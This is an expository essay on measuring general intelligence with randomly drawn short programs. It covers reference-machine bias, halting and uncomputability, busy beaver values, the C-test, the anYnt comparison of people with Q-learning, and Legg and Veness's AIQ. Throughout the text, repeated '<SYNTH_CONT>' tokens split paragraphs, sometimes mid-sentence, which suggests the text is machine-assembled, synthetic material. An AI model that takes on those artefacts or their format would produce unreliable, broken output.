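This doesn't prevent accidental bias. Alexander mentions a language that makes environments more complex if their first observation is an odd number, so an agent that was helpless in all such environments might lose almost none of its score. Ordinary languages introduce milder biases. Legg and Veness expect a test based on Lisp, a programming language built around lists, to favour agents that handle lists well, and one based on Prolog to favour skill with logical rules. Tests based on very simple machines emphasise small mathematical and logical puzzles like those in some IQ tests.

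Practice can reduce the advantage of systems that happen to suit the language. Legg and Veness think a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. For example, a good learner that lost everything by pressing left in hundreds of samples would have good reason to press right. But Legg and Veness expect the choice of machine to still matter for more limited agents, which include every system anyone can build.

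An examiner could instead choose a language with a useful bias. Legg and Veness describe a complex reference machine that simulates the real world, so that each challenge comes up in the test about as often as it does in life. A less ambitious machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Such machines are much harder to build than BF. The examiner could also use a language model trained on human writing as the reference machine, or draw tasks directly from human life. With any of these choices, the examiner can no longer claim that the test favours no particular kind of world.

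Alexander argues that when a definition has to depend on arbitrary choices, philosophers should leave those choices open as parameters instead of hiding them in the definition. For an n-bit test, this means naming the language with every score. "This system has an intelligence of 0.4" isn't an objective claim, because another language could give a completely different number. Naming the language makes the claim objective, as in "This system solves 40% of random 300-bit problems in lambda calculus", which anyone with the same software can check.

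A ranking is more convincing if it holds in several languages whose designers worked independently. If one system beats another in lambda calculus, BF and Lisp, a peculiarity of one language is unlikely to be the reason. But people designed all three languages, and Müller's renaming argument shows that endless others have the same formal standing. Some of those would reverse the ranking.

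## Can the answers be marked?

An examiner can't mark every problem that a universal language can describe in n bits. No program can work out all the right answers, and standard set theory can't settle some questions of a few thousand bits. Even when the program behind a sequence is easy to run, the terms shown may fit several rules that give different later terms. An examiner can leave these problems out, but the test then no longer covers everything the language can express.

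### Programs that may never answer

Suppose a program has printed seven terms of a sequence, and the examiner needs the eighth for the answer key. After an hour the program is still running. It may print the term in the next second, or never. This difficulty comes from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever finish.

Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts resembles the construction of the contrary sequences that defeat a predictor. If such a program H existed, one could write another program that applies H to its own text, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output would be wrong in either case.

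The same obstacle makes Kolmogorov complexity impossible to compute in general. Running all programs in order of length and taking the first that prints x doesn't reliably give K(x), because some of the shorter programs will still be running, and any of them might print x later. No other method works for every string either. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could compute K. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one with a K above 1,000,000. It would need 5,000 bits for computing K, about 20 for the number and perhaps a few hundred for the rest. So a program of fewer than 6,000 bits would print a string whose shortest program has more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

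An examiner who asks for the shortest program that prints a given string can therefore see which of two answers is shorter, but often can't tell whether it is the shortest possible. Checker problems avoid part of this difficulty, because the examiner can run the checker on whatever the solver submits. A blank answer is still hard to mark, because the solver may have missed a solution or there may not be one. In the puzzle that asks for a new cycle in the Collatz process, there may be no such cycle, so a solver that finds nothing may have done as well as possible. ProofAtlas, a site for AI-driven mathematics, listed the full Collatz conjecture as still open beside a partial result of September 2026. The examiner can count the problems a system solves but may not know how many have solutions, so a score of 40% could be poor or nearly perfect.

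### How short can an unanswerable question be?

The busy beaver game, invented by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, helps to answer this question. It uses Turing machines that start on an endless tape of zeros. Each machine has n states and a table that specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next for each combination of state and tape symbol. The winner is the machine that runs for the most steps before halting, and S(n) is that number of steps. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how to find the winner in principle: list all the machines, simulate them, discard those that will never halt, and record how long the others take. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether any n-state machine halts, because a machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt.

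Researchers have tended to underestimate how far they would get. In 1963 Radó called the case of four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) is 107 in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof required classifying 181,385,789 machines, and the proof checker Coq verified the result. General methods dealt with all but 13 of the machines, and those 13 needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

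Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). On October 30, 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided machines with six states, or 608 after merging equivalent ones, although AI had helped to settle many others. One undecided machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails, the chance of this starts with more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point. An examiner might accept "never halts" on this evidence, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does.

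State counts are easy to convert into bits. The table of an n-state machine has 2n entries, and each is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 4n instructions. So there are (4n + 1)^(2n) possible tables. For five states this is 21^10, or 16.7 trillion, and specifying one takes about 44 bits.

| States | Bits | Machine | Does it halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Any five-state machine | Known in every case |
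| 6 | 56 | Antihydra | Open |
| 15 | 178 | Tests a conjecture by Paul Erdős in number theory | Open in 2025 |
| 25 | 333 | Looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture | Open |
| 215 | 4,192 | Looks for a contradiction in set theory | Set theory can't prove that it never halts |
| 744 | 17,171 | Looks for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis | Never, as a proof of November 2026 implies |

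Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The 25-state machine tries the even numbers in turn and halts at the first exception. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) explains that one could decide such a conjecture by running the machine for more steps than the busy beaver value and seeing whether it had halted. The numbers are far too large for anyone to do this. In June 2026 De Econometrist (2026) examined a flawed proof of Goldbach's conjecture and described the conjecture as unsolved, and there was no news of a valid proof by early December.

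The bit counts are upper limits, because someone may find a smaller machine for the same conjecture. An early Goldbach machine had 4,888 states, or about 139,000 bits. In November 2024 a participant in an online discussion (Lean community, 2024) reduced it to 25 states, which makes the test about 400 times shorter.

The Riemann machine shows that a question can become markable even if its answers couldn't be marked before. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI model Claude produced a proof with 17 million lines of Lean, a proof language, on November 20, 2026. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

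The set theory machine is a harder case. It searches all possible proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this machine runs forever. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) explains that proving the value of S(n) would require proving that such a machine never stops, so from some n onwards the theory can't prove the value. A stronger theory can settle the 215-state machine, but it too will leave some machines undecided.

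Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behavior ZF set theory can't settle. It had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records that the smallest known machine of this kind shrank from 432 states to 215 in October 2026 alone, partly with help from ChatGPT and Claude. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough. A 20-state machine takes about 254 bits to describe, so if he is right, a 300-bit test in this language would include questions that standard mathematics can't answer.

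Such questions are very rare in a random sample, at least for small n. The systematic list of six-state machines has about 33 billion entries with most duplicates removed, and only about one in 25 million is undecided. An examiner who drew 18,450 machines from the list would have less than a 0.1% chance of drawing an undecided one. The proportion of undecided machines could be much higher at larger sizes.

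### Stopping the clock

An examiner can make every question answerable by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps and asking what it has printed by then, instead of whether it ever halts. Running the program gives the answer. Ozelim and Zenil stop programs after 1,024 steps, and Legg and Veness also use a time limit.

A limit of 47,176,870 steps is long enough for every five-state machine that ever halts, but no usable limit is long enough for all the six-state machines that do. One six-state machine is known to halt, but only after a number of steps greater than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

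The test therefore leaves out problems that fit into n bits but take too long to run, so the definition depends partly on the time limit the examiner chooses. The limit can also remove the need for insight, because a solver that can read the program can run the 1,024 steps itself. Showing that a machine never halts, by contrast, may require understanding how it works.

A time limit makes complexity computable as well. The examiner counts only programs that print x within t steps, so the examiner can run every shorter program for t steps and see which ones print x. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time, is also computable. For all programs of up to 20 bits and a limit of 1,000 steps, this check takes about two billion steps, or a few seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, as in universal search.

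The drawback is that anything whose only short description takes too long to run counts as complex. For example, a short program can print the thousand digits of π that start at the 10^30th digit, but it would take so long that the digits would look random under any practical time limit.

### Sequences with more than one right answer

Even with a time limit, a correct answer key can be unfair. In the toy language of start, step and modulus, fourteen descriptions produce 0, 1, 2. Eight of them continue with 3, and the other six have a modulus of 3 and go back to 0, so a solver that sees only 0, 1, 2 can't know what comes next. If the examiner drew one of the six, a solver that answered 3 would lose the mark even though 3 was the better guess. After 3, 2, 1, 0 there are five possible continuations (3, 4, 5, 6 and 7), and the most common one is right only a third of the time.

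In the toy language, eight terms always determine the continuation. In a universal language no number of terms is enough, because a program can print the given terms and then anything else. A continuation is usually accepted because its rule is the shortest, as when 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8. But K is uncomputable, so the examiner may have missed a shorter rule that gives a different answer.

Hernández-Orallo's solution is to use only unquestionable items, meaning puzzles for which no rival rule of similar length gives a different continuation. The examiner sets a margin for what counts as similar. If the intended rule takes 20 bits and the margin is five, the examiner runs all programs of up to 25 bits for a limited time and throws the item out if any of them fits the terms shown but continues differently. On the items that remain, a solver that prefers short rules has no good reason to give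 a different answer.

The margin can't be very large, because there is always a rival program that follows the intended rule for all the terms shown and then prints something else. For a sequence of 1,000 terms, this rival needs at most about ten extra bits to specify where the change comes, plus some for the change itself. Showing ten times as many terms adds only three or four bits. The method also works only for short programs, since each extra bit doubles the number of rivals to check.

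Discarding ambiguous items changes what the test contains. If the examiner shows four terms of each sequence in the toy language, 28 of the 256 descriptions share those terms with another description that continues differently. These 28 include every description whose sequence begins 0, 1, 2, 3, because some continue with 4 and others go back to 0, so the examiner would have to discard plain counting. The test would also no longer measure how well a system judges uncertain evidence. The examiner could instead keep the ambiguous items and ask for probabilities. After 0, 1, 2, a good solver would give 3 a probability of 8/14 and 0 a probability of 6/14, and the examiner could give more marks for probabilities closer to these.

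### Problems with a fast checker

Ambiguity doesn't matter if the examiner accepts any answer that passes a check, as in Smith's intelligence test. In each round, one program generates a problem and some secret data, which it passes only to the program that scores the answer. Both programs must be fast, meaning that their running time grows at most polynomially with the length of their input. The solver can try any number of answers before requesting the next problem, and its points add up over time.

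The secret data can also take care of blank answers. For instance, a generator could multiply two large primes, keep them secret, and ask for a factor of the product. The examiner then knows that a solution exists, even if nobody could find it by starting from the product. (Smith's own example is small enough to do by hand: find a factor of 9797.)

Smith insists on fast checking because the examiner otherwise couldn't justify the marks to a sceptic. He thinks this requirement excludes little of value. An examiner could still ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than 200 pages, or for a physical theory that explains given data, with a proof that it does. He argues that a system that could answer such questions as well as any fast program can would be better than any human mathematician or physicist. Alpöge's proof is a good example of fast marking, though its 17 million lines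 far exceed Smith's page limit.

Halting questions fit this format if the solver must prove its answer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that proving busy beaver values would make an ambitious benchmark for machine intelligence. But a solver that correctly answers "never halts" without a proof gets no credit, and no such proof exists in ZF for the 215-state machine. More generally, it is often easy to check a solution but hard to check a claim that none exists.

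Fast checking doesn't make a problem reasonable, either. Smith describes a test in which the solver must guess N secret coin tosses in round N. The guesses are quick to check, but no solver can expect to score more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 point in total, however many rounds it plays.

Smith's method is also hard to combine with random n-bit problems. If the examiner draws checkers at random, nobody has ensured that a solution exists, and many checkers will reject every answer. The examiner could instead draw a random program and a random input, run the program for a limited time, and ask for any input that produces the same output. Each problem then has at least one solution and is easy to mark, but the test consists entirely of working backwards from a program's output to an input.

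### Can a test certify generality?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no procedure could certify general intelligence in every system. Majumdar defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Whether a system qualifies depends only on its behaviour, so Majumdar applies Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it behaves that way.

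Suppose an engineer changes a system known to be general so that it first runs an unrelated program and starts on its task only when that program halts. The changed system is general only if the program halts, so a procedure that could certify every system would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Majumdar concludes that AI systems can't reliably certify themselves or their successors either, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certification are ill-posed.

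Rice's theorem is about programs that can run for any length of time, but Majumdar's definition includes a resource budget. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite test with a time limit. An examiner could run the changed system on every problem in a 20-bit test, and if the unrelated program took too long, the system would fail. A 300-bit test is too big to run this way, but because of its size rather than undecidability.

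Majumdar also objects to defining general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem. If the problems include halting questions about arbitrary programs, no system can solve them all. If they are restricted until a system can, it succeeds only because of the restriction, and "universal problem solver" is just a new name for competence in a limited domain. The first point is a good reason not to demand a perfect score. The second is less convincing against an n-bit test. The language, n and the time limit do determine what the score means, but the domain can still be extremely broad, and an examiner who states all three has specified it exactly.

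A score on a sample of problems shows less than a certificate of generality would. If a system solves 62% of 18,450 random problems, with ten minutes for each, that result is only an estimate, accurate to within about a percentage point, of the share of all the problems it would solve under the same conditions. Majumdar proves that no finite record of results can settle whether a system is general for every possible distribution of tasks, since the tasks it fails at might be common. In an n-bit test, however, the examiner has fixed the distribution by drawing random bits.

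The estimate is less reliable if the system has already learned something about the sample. Majumdar gives an upper limit of √(2I/N) on the average gap between the sampled score and the true one. Here N is the number of problems and I is the information the system has absorbed about them, measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). With 18,450 problems, 100 bits of leaked information could raise the score by up to 8.7 percentage points on average. If the examiner draws the sample after the developers have finished the system, I is zero and so is the average gap.

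## What did the first tests built from small programs find?

Between 1998 and 2011, researchers built three tests from small programs or short random patterns. In the first, people did worse as the underlying programs became more complex, and their scores agreed well with their IQ test results. In the second, 20 people from a university department did no better than a simple learning program. The third ranked six AI programs in the order its makers expected, but only when the programs had plenty of time to learn. None of the three tests gave people and machines the same problems from a general-purpose language, so how people would compare with machines on a real n-bit test remained unknown.

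### Letter series from a three-register machine

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that Chaitin may have been the first to propose testing intelligence with problems of measured complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the first such test, the C-test (C for comprehension), in 1998. Its items are letter series like those in many IQ tests.

The series come from a very simple imaginary computer with three registers, each holding one letter. The alphabet is circular, so a follows z. The examiner searches all short programs to find each series' Levin complexity, which combines program length and running time and serves as the measure of difficulty. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and the interleaved series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. The test-taker has to continue each series. For example, the next letter in c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d,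 which has a difficulty of 14, is d.

The C-test accepts only unquestionable items, and the same search finds the ambiguous ones. In Hernández-Orallo's examples, the series a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b, but a, b, b, c, c is ambiguous. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. The programs for these two rules are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly better.

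According to Legg and Hutter, this restriction also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. A rule that is much simpler than its rivals on one machine will often be simpler on another too. They also note that the invariance theorem holds for Levin complexity only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. Otherwise, changing the machine could add much more than a constant to a rule's complexity.

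### How people did on the C-test

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) plots people's results for difficulties from 7 to 14. The share of correct answers fell as the difficulty rose. The same people also took a standard IQ test, and *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) reports a high correlation between the two sets of scores. This was encouraging because the difficulty of a C-test item comes from a calculation about programs, not from how many people get it wrong, as in an ordinary IQ test.

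The scoring differs from the Legg-Hutter score, which later researchers often described as a generalisation of the C-test. The C-test has the same number of items at every difficulty h, and the score is

I = Σ h^e × (share of items of difficulty h that the test-taker gets right), summed over all difficulties.

The examiner chooses the exponent e. If e is 0, all difficulties count equally. If e is 1, items of difficulty 14 count twice as much as items of difficulty 7. With simplicity weighting, the harder items would count only 1/128 as much as the easier ones.

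Suppose a test covers difficulties from 7 to 14, and someone gets every item right up to 10, half the items at 11 and 12, and none at 13 and 14. The table shows how much the weights matter in this case.

| Weight of an item of difficulty h | Score, as a share of the maximum | Share of the maximum that depends on difficulties 11 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all (e = 0) | 62.5% | 50% |
| h (e = 1) | 54% | 60% |
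| 2^-h | 96.5% | 6% |

With the last set of weights, this person would get almost full marks despite failing most of the harder items. Hernández-Orallo thinks hard items should count at least as much as easy ones. The total could then grow without limit as the examiner adds harder items, but in practice scores drop to almost nothing above some difficulty. An examiner can therefore focus on the narrow range of difficulties in which a test-taker begins to fail.

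### Why the C-test stayed small

The drawback of grading items by exhaustive search is the amount of computation it takes. Legg and Veness report that computing the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. This implies that each extra symbol multiplies the work by about 6.6. At a billion programs per second, the search would take a little over half an hour for 15 symbols and most of a year for 20.

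The search also raises a problem for the test. To grade an item, the computer has to find the rule behind the series, which also gives it the answer. Any machine that can run programs in the C-test's language can therefore get full marks, given enough time, by repeating the examiner's search. A high score is more impressive in a person because a person can't run two trillion programs.

The makers of the C-test had planned to give it to machines too. Then in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a fairly simple program that did about as well as a person on several ordinary IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the program exploited the small number of question formats in these tests, such as finding a missing letter or number, or a prefix that completes two or more words. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues take this result to confirm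 that the C-test isn't universal either. But the evidence is indirect, since the program took IQ tests written by people. A test that draws on every short program in a language has many more kinds of rule than an IQ test has formats, though a programmer could still write a solver just for letter series.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* mentions another criticism, that the C-test is static. The test-taker sees a series and gives an answer, and nothing it does affects what it sees next. For this reason, Legg and Veness don't consider the C-test a complete test of intelligence. An agent in an unknown environment has to decide when to try something new and when to stick with what has worked, which a letter series never requires.

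### A test that the examiner can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an interactive test meant to suit any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test gives harder environments to test-takers that do well, because otherwise it could take a very long time to reach the right level. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the first prototypes, compares the slow alternative to testing people and donkeys on mazes while adding only one wall at a time.

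Hernández-Orallo and Dowe build on Legg and Hutter's definition but find it unsuitable as a practical test. An examiner who favours simpler environments when drawing them will keep getting the same few simple ones. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also doubt that an agent solving everything below 20 bits and nothing above is necessarily more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at every level.

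The anytime test therefore admits only environments that meet certain conditions:

- Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random gets an average of 0. The score is the average reward per step, because a total of purely positive rewards would go up simply because the test lasted longer.
- The agent's actions can always affect its later rewards. This excludes environments that pay the same whatever the agent does. It also excludes traps like the one in Hutter's example of heaven and hell.

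These conditions make a short test more informative, because the agent can influence the result in every environment. They also stop the test from covering all problems of a given length. A random program may well contain a trap, but in a test without traps, an agent gets no credit for avoiding irreversible mistakes.

Checking whether an arbitrary program meets the conditions would take a great deal of computation or even be impossible. Hernández-Orallo therefore designed a class of environments that meet them automatically. Each environment is a set of cells that the agent moves between, along with two other characters, Good and Evil. Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves penalties of the same size. Because both follow the same rules, an agent that moves at random gains as much from Good as it loses to Evil.

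### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried out a simplified version of this test as part of the anYnt project. In it, Good and Evil repeat a fixed list of moves, such as 2, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, without reacting to anything. Each number stands for a route out of a cell, except 0, which means staying put. Rewards last for only one turn, so the player has to work out where Good will go next and get there at the same time.

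Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest allowed 20 moves and the largest 80. All seven together allowed 350 moves, which took a little over 20 minutes at four seconds per move. The larger environments usually had longer lists of moves. The test didn't adapt to the player, and speed didn't count.

The human players were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers aged 20 to 50. They saw the cells as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, since a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint. They were told which symbol was theirs and to collect as many positive rewards as possible, but nothing about Good or Evil. An upward arrow in a green circle indicated a reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle indicated a penalty.

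Their opponent was Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation, meaning each arrangement of the characters in the cells. After every move, it shifts the relevant estimate 5% of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and a share of the estimated future reward. It generally chooses the action with the highest estimate. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned the method for this kind of environment by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each.

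Q-learning played exactly the same environments as the people, and scored slightly higher:

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per move | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward could easily be due to chance. If people and Q-learning were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments. But with only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

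Both Q-learning and people did worse in more complex environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the list of moves with an ordinary file-compression program, as a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Judging by the correlations, this measure accounts for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's results and 7% in people's. The number of cells made no significant difference to either's results.

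Neither came close to the highest possible score. Insa Cabrera's thesis includes a much longer test of 10,000 moves in an environment with eight cells. A simple program that moved to Good's cell whenever it was within reach averaged almost 0.5, and one that could see the next moves in advance averaged about 0.83. Q-learning slowly approached 0.625. The first two programs were given Good's identity at the start, while Q-learning and the human players had to learn it.

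A questionnaire helps to explain why people didn't do better. Most said they understood the game only about halfway through the test and had mostly tried things at random until then. By the time they knew to predict Good's moves, the lists had become long and hard to remember. Many also said the colours of the cells had distracted them while they were working out what led to a reward.

### Is the test too narrow, or are people?

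Insa-Cabrera and colleagues interpret the result to mean that their test misses what people are good at, and conclude that it probably isn't general enough. They don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and point out that the environments suited it well. There was no noise, nothing reacted to the player, and the number of situations was small enough to store in a table. Each environment was also independent of the others, so people had little chance to build on what they had already learned.

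Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the random choice of environments for Q-learning's lead over people. Short random patterns almost never produce anything like a society, or a series of problems in which each solution helps with the next, and people may owe much of their success to handling such situations. They propose giving more weight to environments with other agents and opportunities to accumulate knowledge. A longer test of the same kind might not help people, because Q-learning needs many moves to reach its best performance and could extend its lead.

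Another experiment in the thesis supports the idea that the environments were unusually convenient for Q-learning. Insa Cabrera put several players into the same environment, where they didn't compete for rewards and could safely ignore each other. Q-learning did worse than it had alone, because its table treats every arrangement of the characters as a new situation. With nine cells, Good, Evil and one player can be arranged in 648 ways, since Good and Evil never share a cell. Adding three players raises the number to 472,392, far more than Q-learning could visit in 10,000 moves. People might quickly notice that the other players didn't matter, but nobody tested people in this version.

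Legg and Veness object that the experiment differed considerably from Legg and Hutter's definition, because the routes between cells and the lists of moves were random and not generated by a general-purpose language. They suspect that Q-learning matched people because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. If so, the result is weak evidence of how people would do on an n-bit test, where short programs can produce much richer structure.

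The result could also mean that people are less general than they think. Stuart Armstrong had argued for something like this in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, where he said that people would be hopeless at predicting random complicated Turing machines. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict them, and Armstrong answered that every measure of intelligence not based on humans seems to rank people fairly low. The commenter also pointed out that people learn chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared them. Armstrong thought that this depended heavily on people building on the work of earlier generations. Test-takers in the anYnt experiment had no earlier work on Good and Evil to build on.

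The experiment gives Armstrong's view only modest support. It suggests that people have no great advantage in the first 20 minutes of an unfamiliar task with no recognisable content. But these environments were small, and players often struggled to discover the aim of the game. A random complicated program would pose a different problem, since even someone who knew exactly what to predict might be unable to predict it.

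Rejecting a test because people don't win also risks circular reasoning. Insa Cabrera says he assumes without testing that people are superior to Q-learning. This is reasonable, since people can do many things that Q-learning can't. But if researchers keep changing the environments until people win, the test will measure how similar a system is to people, which the anytime test was supposed to avoid.

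### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is much closer to an n-bit test, because its environments are random programs in a universal language. They chose BF, whose eight instructions move along a tape, add or subtract one, read, write, and begin or end a loop. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, so random programs are easy to produce. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, because otherwise every environment would be completely predictable.

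Each cycle of the test works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, which the program can read along with the agent's earlier actions.
2. The program runs for at most 1,000 steps.
3. The first symbol that the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. The next symbol is the observation.
4. The agent receives both and chooses its next action.

For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice. If the symbols are 0 to 4, action 4 brings the highest reward and action 0 the lowest. An agent that tries all five can soon learn to choose 4 every time.

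Every program also begins with a bit that determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards. In the reversed version of `,..`, the best action is 0. If a program gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does, its reversed version always gives −100, and the two average to 0. An agent that acts at random therefore has an AIQ of 0, and an agent can score above 0 only by responding to its rewards or observations. Legg and Veness ran both versions of each program, which also made their estimates more accurate.

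The test excludes programs that exceed 1,000 steps in any cycle. To exclude fewer, Legg and Veness stop a program for the rest of the cycle once it tries to write more symbols than it needs to. They also delete pointless code, such as a plus followed immediately by a minus. About 90% of programs then finish on time. Legg and Veness expected faster computers to allow a higher limit, but found that raising it had no measurable effect on the scores.

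The AIQ test has a great practical advantage over the C-test because nobody has to calculate how complex an environment is. Random sampling already favours simple environments. But the examiner knows the length of only one program for each environment, and a much shorter program may produce the same environment. Unlike a C-test score, an AIQ score therefore can't be reliably broken down by difficulty.

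### How six agents ranked

Legg and Veness tested six agents in environments with five symbols. After 100,000 cycles per program, the order from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, and ignores all observations |
| Q(0) | Uses the basic form of Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward |
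| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict its environment and simulates possible futures before acting |

Legg and Veness tested each agent on 10,000 programs, except MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, which they tested on fewer because it needs so much computing power. If the 10,000 programs had been simple random draws, the margin of error would be at most 2.7 points on the scale from −100 to 100, by Hoeffding's inequality.

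With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which lost its lead. Its model of the environment is powerful but takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do well in short runs too, but failed. AIQ's ranking therefore depends on the length of the run, which Legg and Hutter had kept out of their definition.

The long runs also make the test too long for people to take. At four seconds per action, 100,000 cycles of a single program would take more than four and a half days without a break, and 10,000 programs would take about 127 years. Shorter runs would be possible, but they would mostly measure how quickly people learn, as the anYnt experiment did with its 20 to 80 moves per environment.

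Legg and Veness regard the ranking as a good sign because agents they expected to be more intelligent got higher scores. They acknowledge that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues reasoned similarly when they doubted their own test because its result was unexpected. The expectation has a firmer basis for AIQ, since each of the more advanced Q-learning agents adds something to a simpler one. Still, all six agents came from the same field of research and were designed to learn from rewards, so the ranking can't show that AIQ would compare very different kinds of system fairly.

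### What changed the scores and what didn't

To see whether the results depended on details of the reference machine, Legg and Veness repeated the comparison with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5. They also gave the agents more symbols to observe, and swapped the order of the reward and the observation. The overall results stayed the same, though learning took longer when there were more possible actions or observations. Giving later rewards less weight had much the same effect as shortening the run. But all these variants were still versions of BF, and Legg and Veness call for tests on other reference machines.

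They also varied the power of MC-AIXI, using 50,000 cycles per program. The more futures it simulated before each action, the higher its AIQ. Letting it use more of its recent history to make predictions helped at first, but its score seemed to level off at a history depth of eight. The margins of error were too large to be certain of this, and more history might help in longer runs. This experiment complements the ranking because it changes only the agent's resources, not its basic design.

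### Environments of 30 symbols

Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs to check whether a test that favours short programs would consist almost entirely of trivial ones. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a considerable share had 20 or more. Their sampling method concentrates on the groups of programs where agents' results vary most, and corrects for this when calculating the score. When they tested the agent HLQ(λ), the method cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer to about 20% and shifted more of the testing to those with 20 to 40.

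Legg and Veness also looked at some of the environments and found that those with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, but by about 30 symbols many seemed "quite incomprehensible". If all nine instructions and the end marker are equally common, 30 symbols amount to about 100 bits. A 300-bit test in the same language could include programs three times as long.

The only evidence from AIQ about how people might do on the test comes from two experts who looked at programs, rather than from people who took it. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, which is why Hernández-Orallo denies that the Legg-Hutter score is the natural extension of the C-test. In a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. For interactive environments, he suggests measuring difficulty by the complexity of the simplest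 policy that does well enough. Freq, an agent that doesn't use its observations, scored above 0 on AIQ, so at least some of the random programs reward an agent for repeating a single action.

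## How do language models score on tests built from programs?

Language models solve most problems whose rule is short or familiar and fail most whose rule is long and unfamiliar. The most detailed evidence comes from C-test ONE, an October 2026 test that uses a small language model as the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models tested, solved 59% of the items. On tests made only of digit strings, models often give the right answer, but the probabilities they assign are far from those of an ideal predictor that favours short programs. Researchers disagree about whether such tests should reward knowledge of human culture.

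### A language model as the reference machine

The original C-test described its letter series in the language of a tiny imaginary computer, so the rules could involve little more than moving through the alphabet. For C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo replaces that computer with Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. A program is a phrase in plain English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by reasoning in writing before giving the terms of the series. The model always picks the most probable next token, so the same phrase produces the same output.

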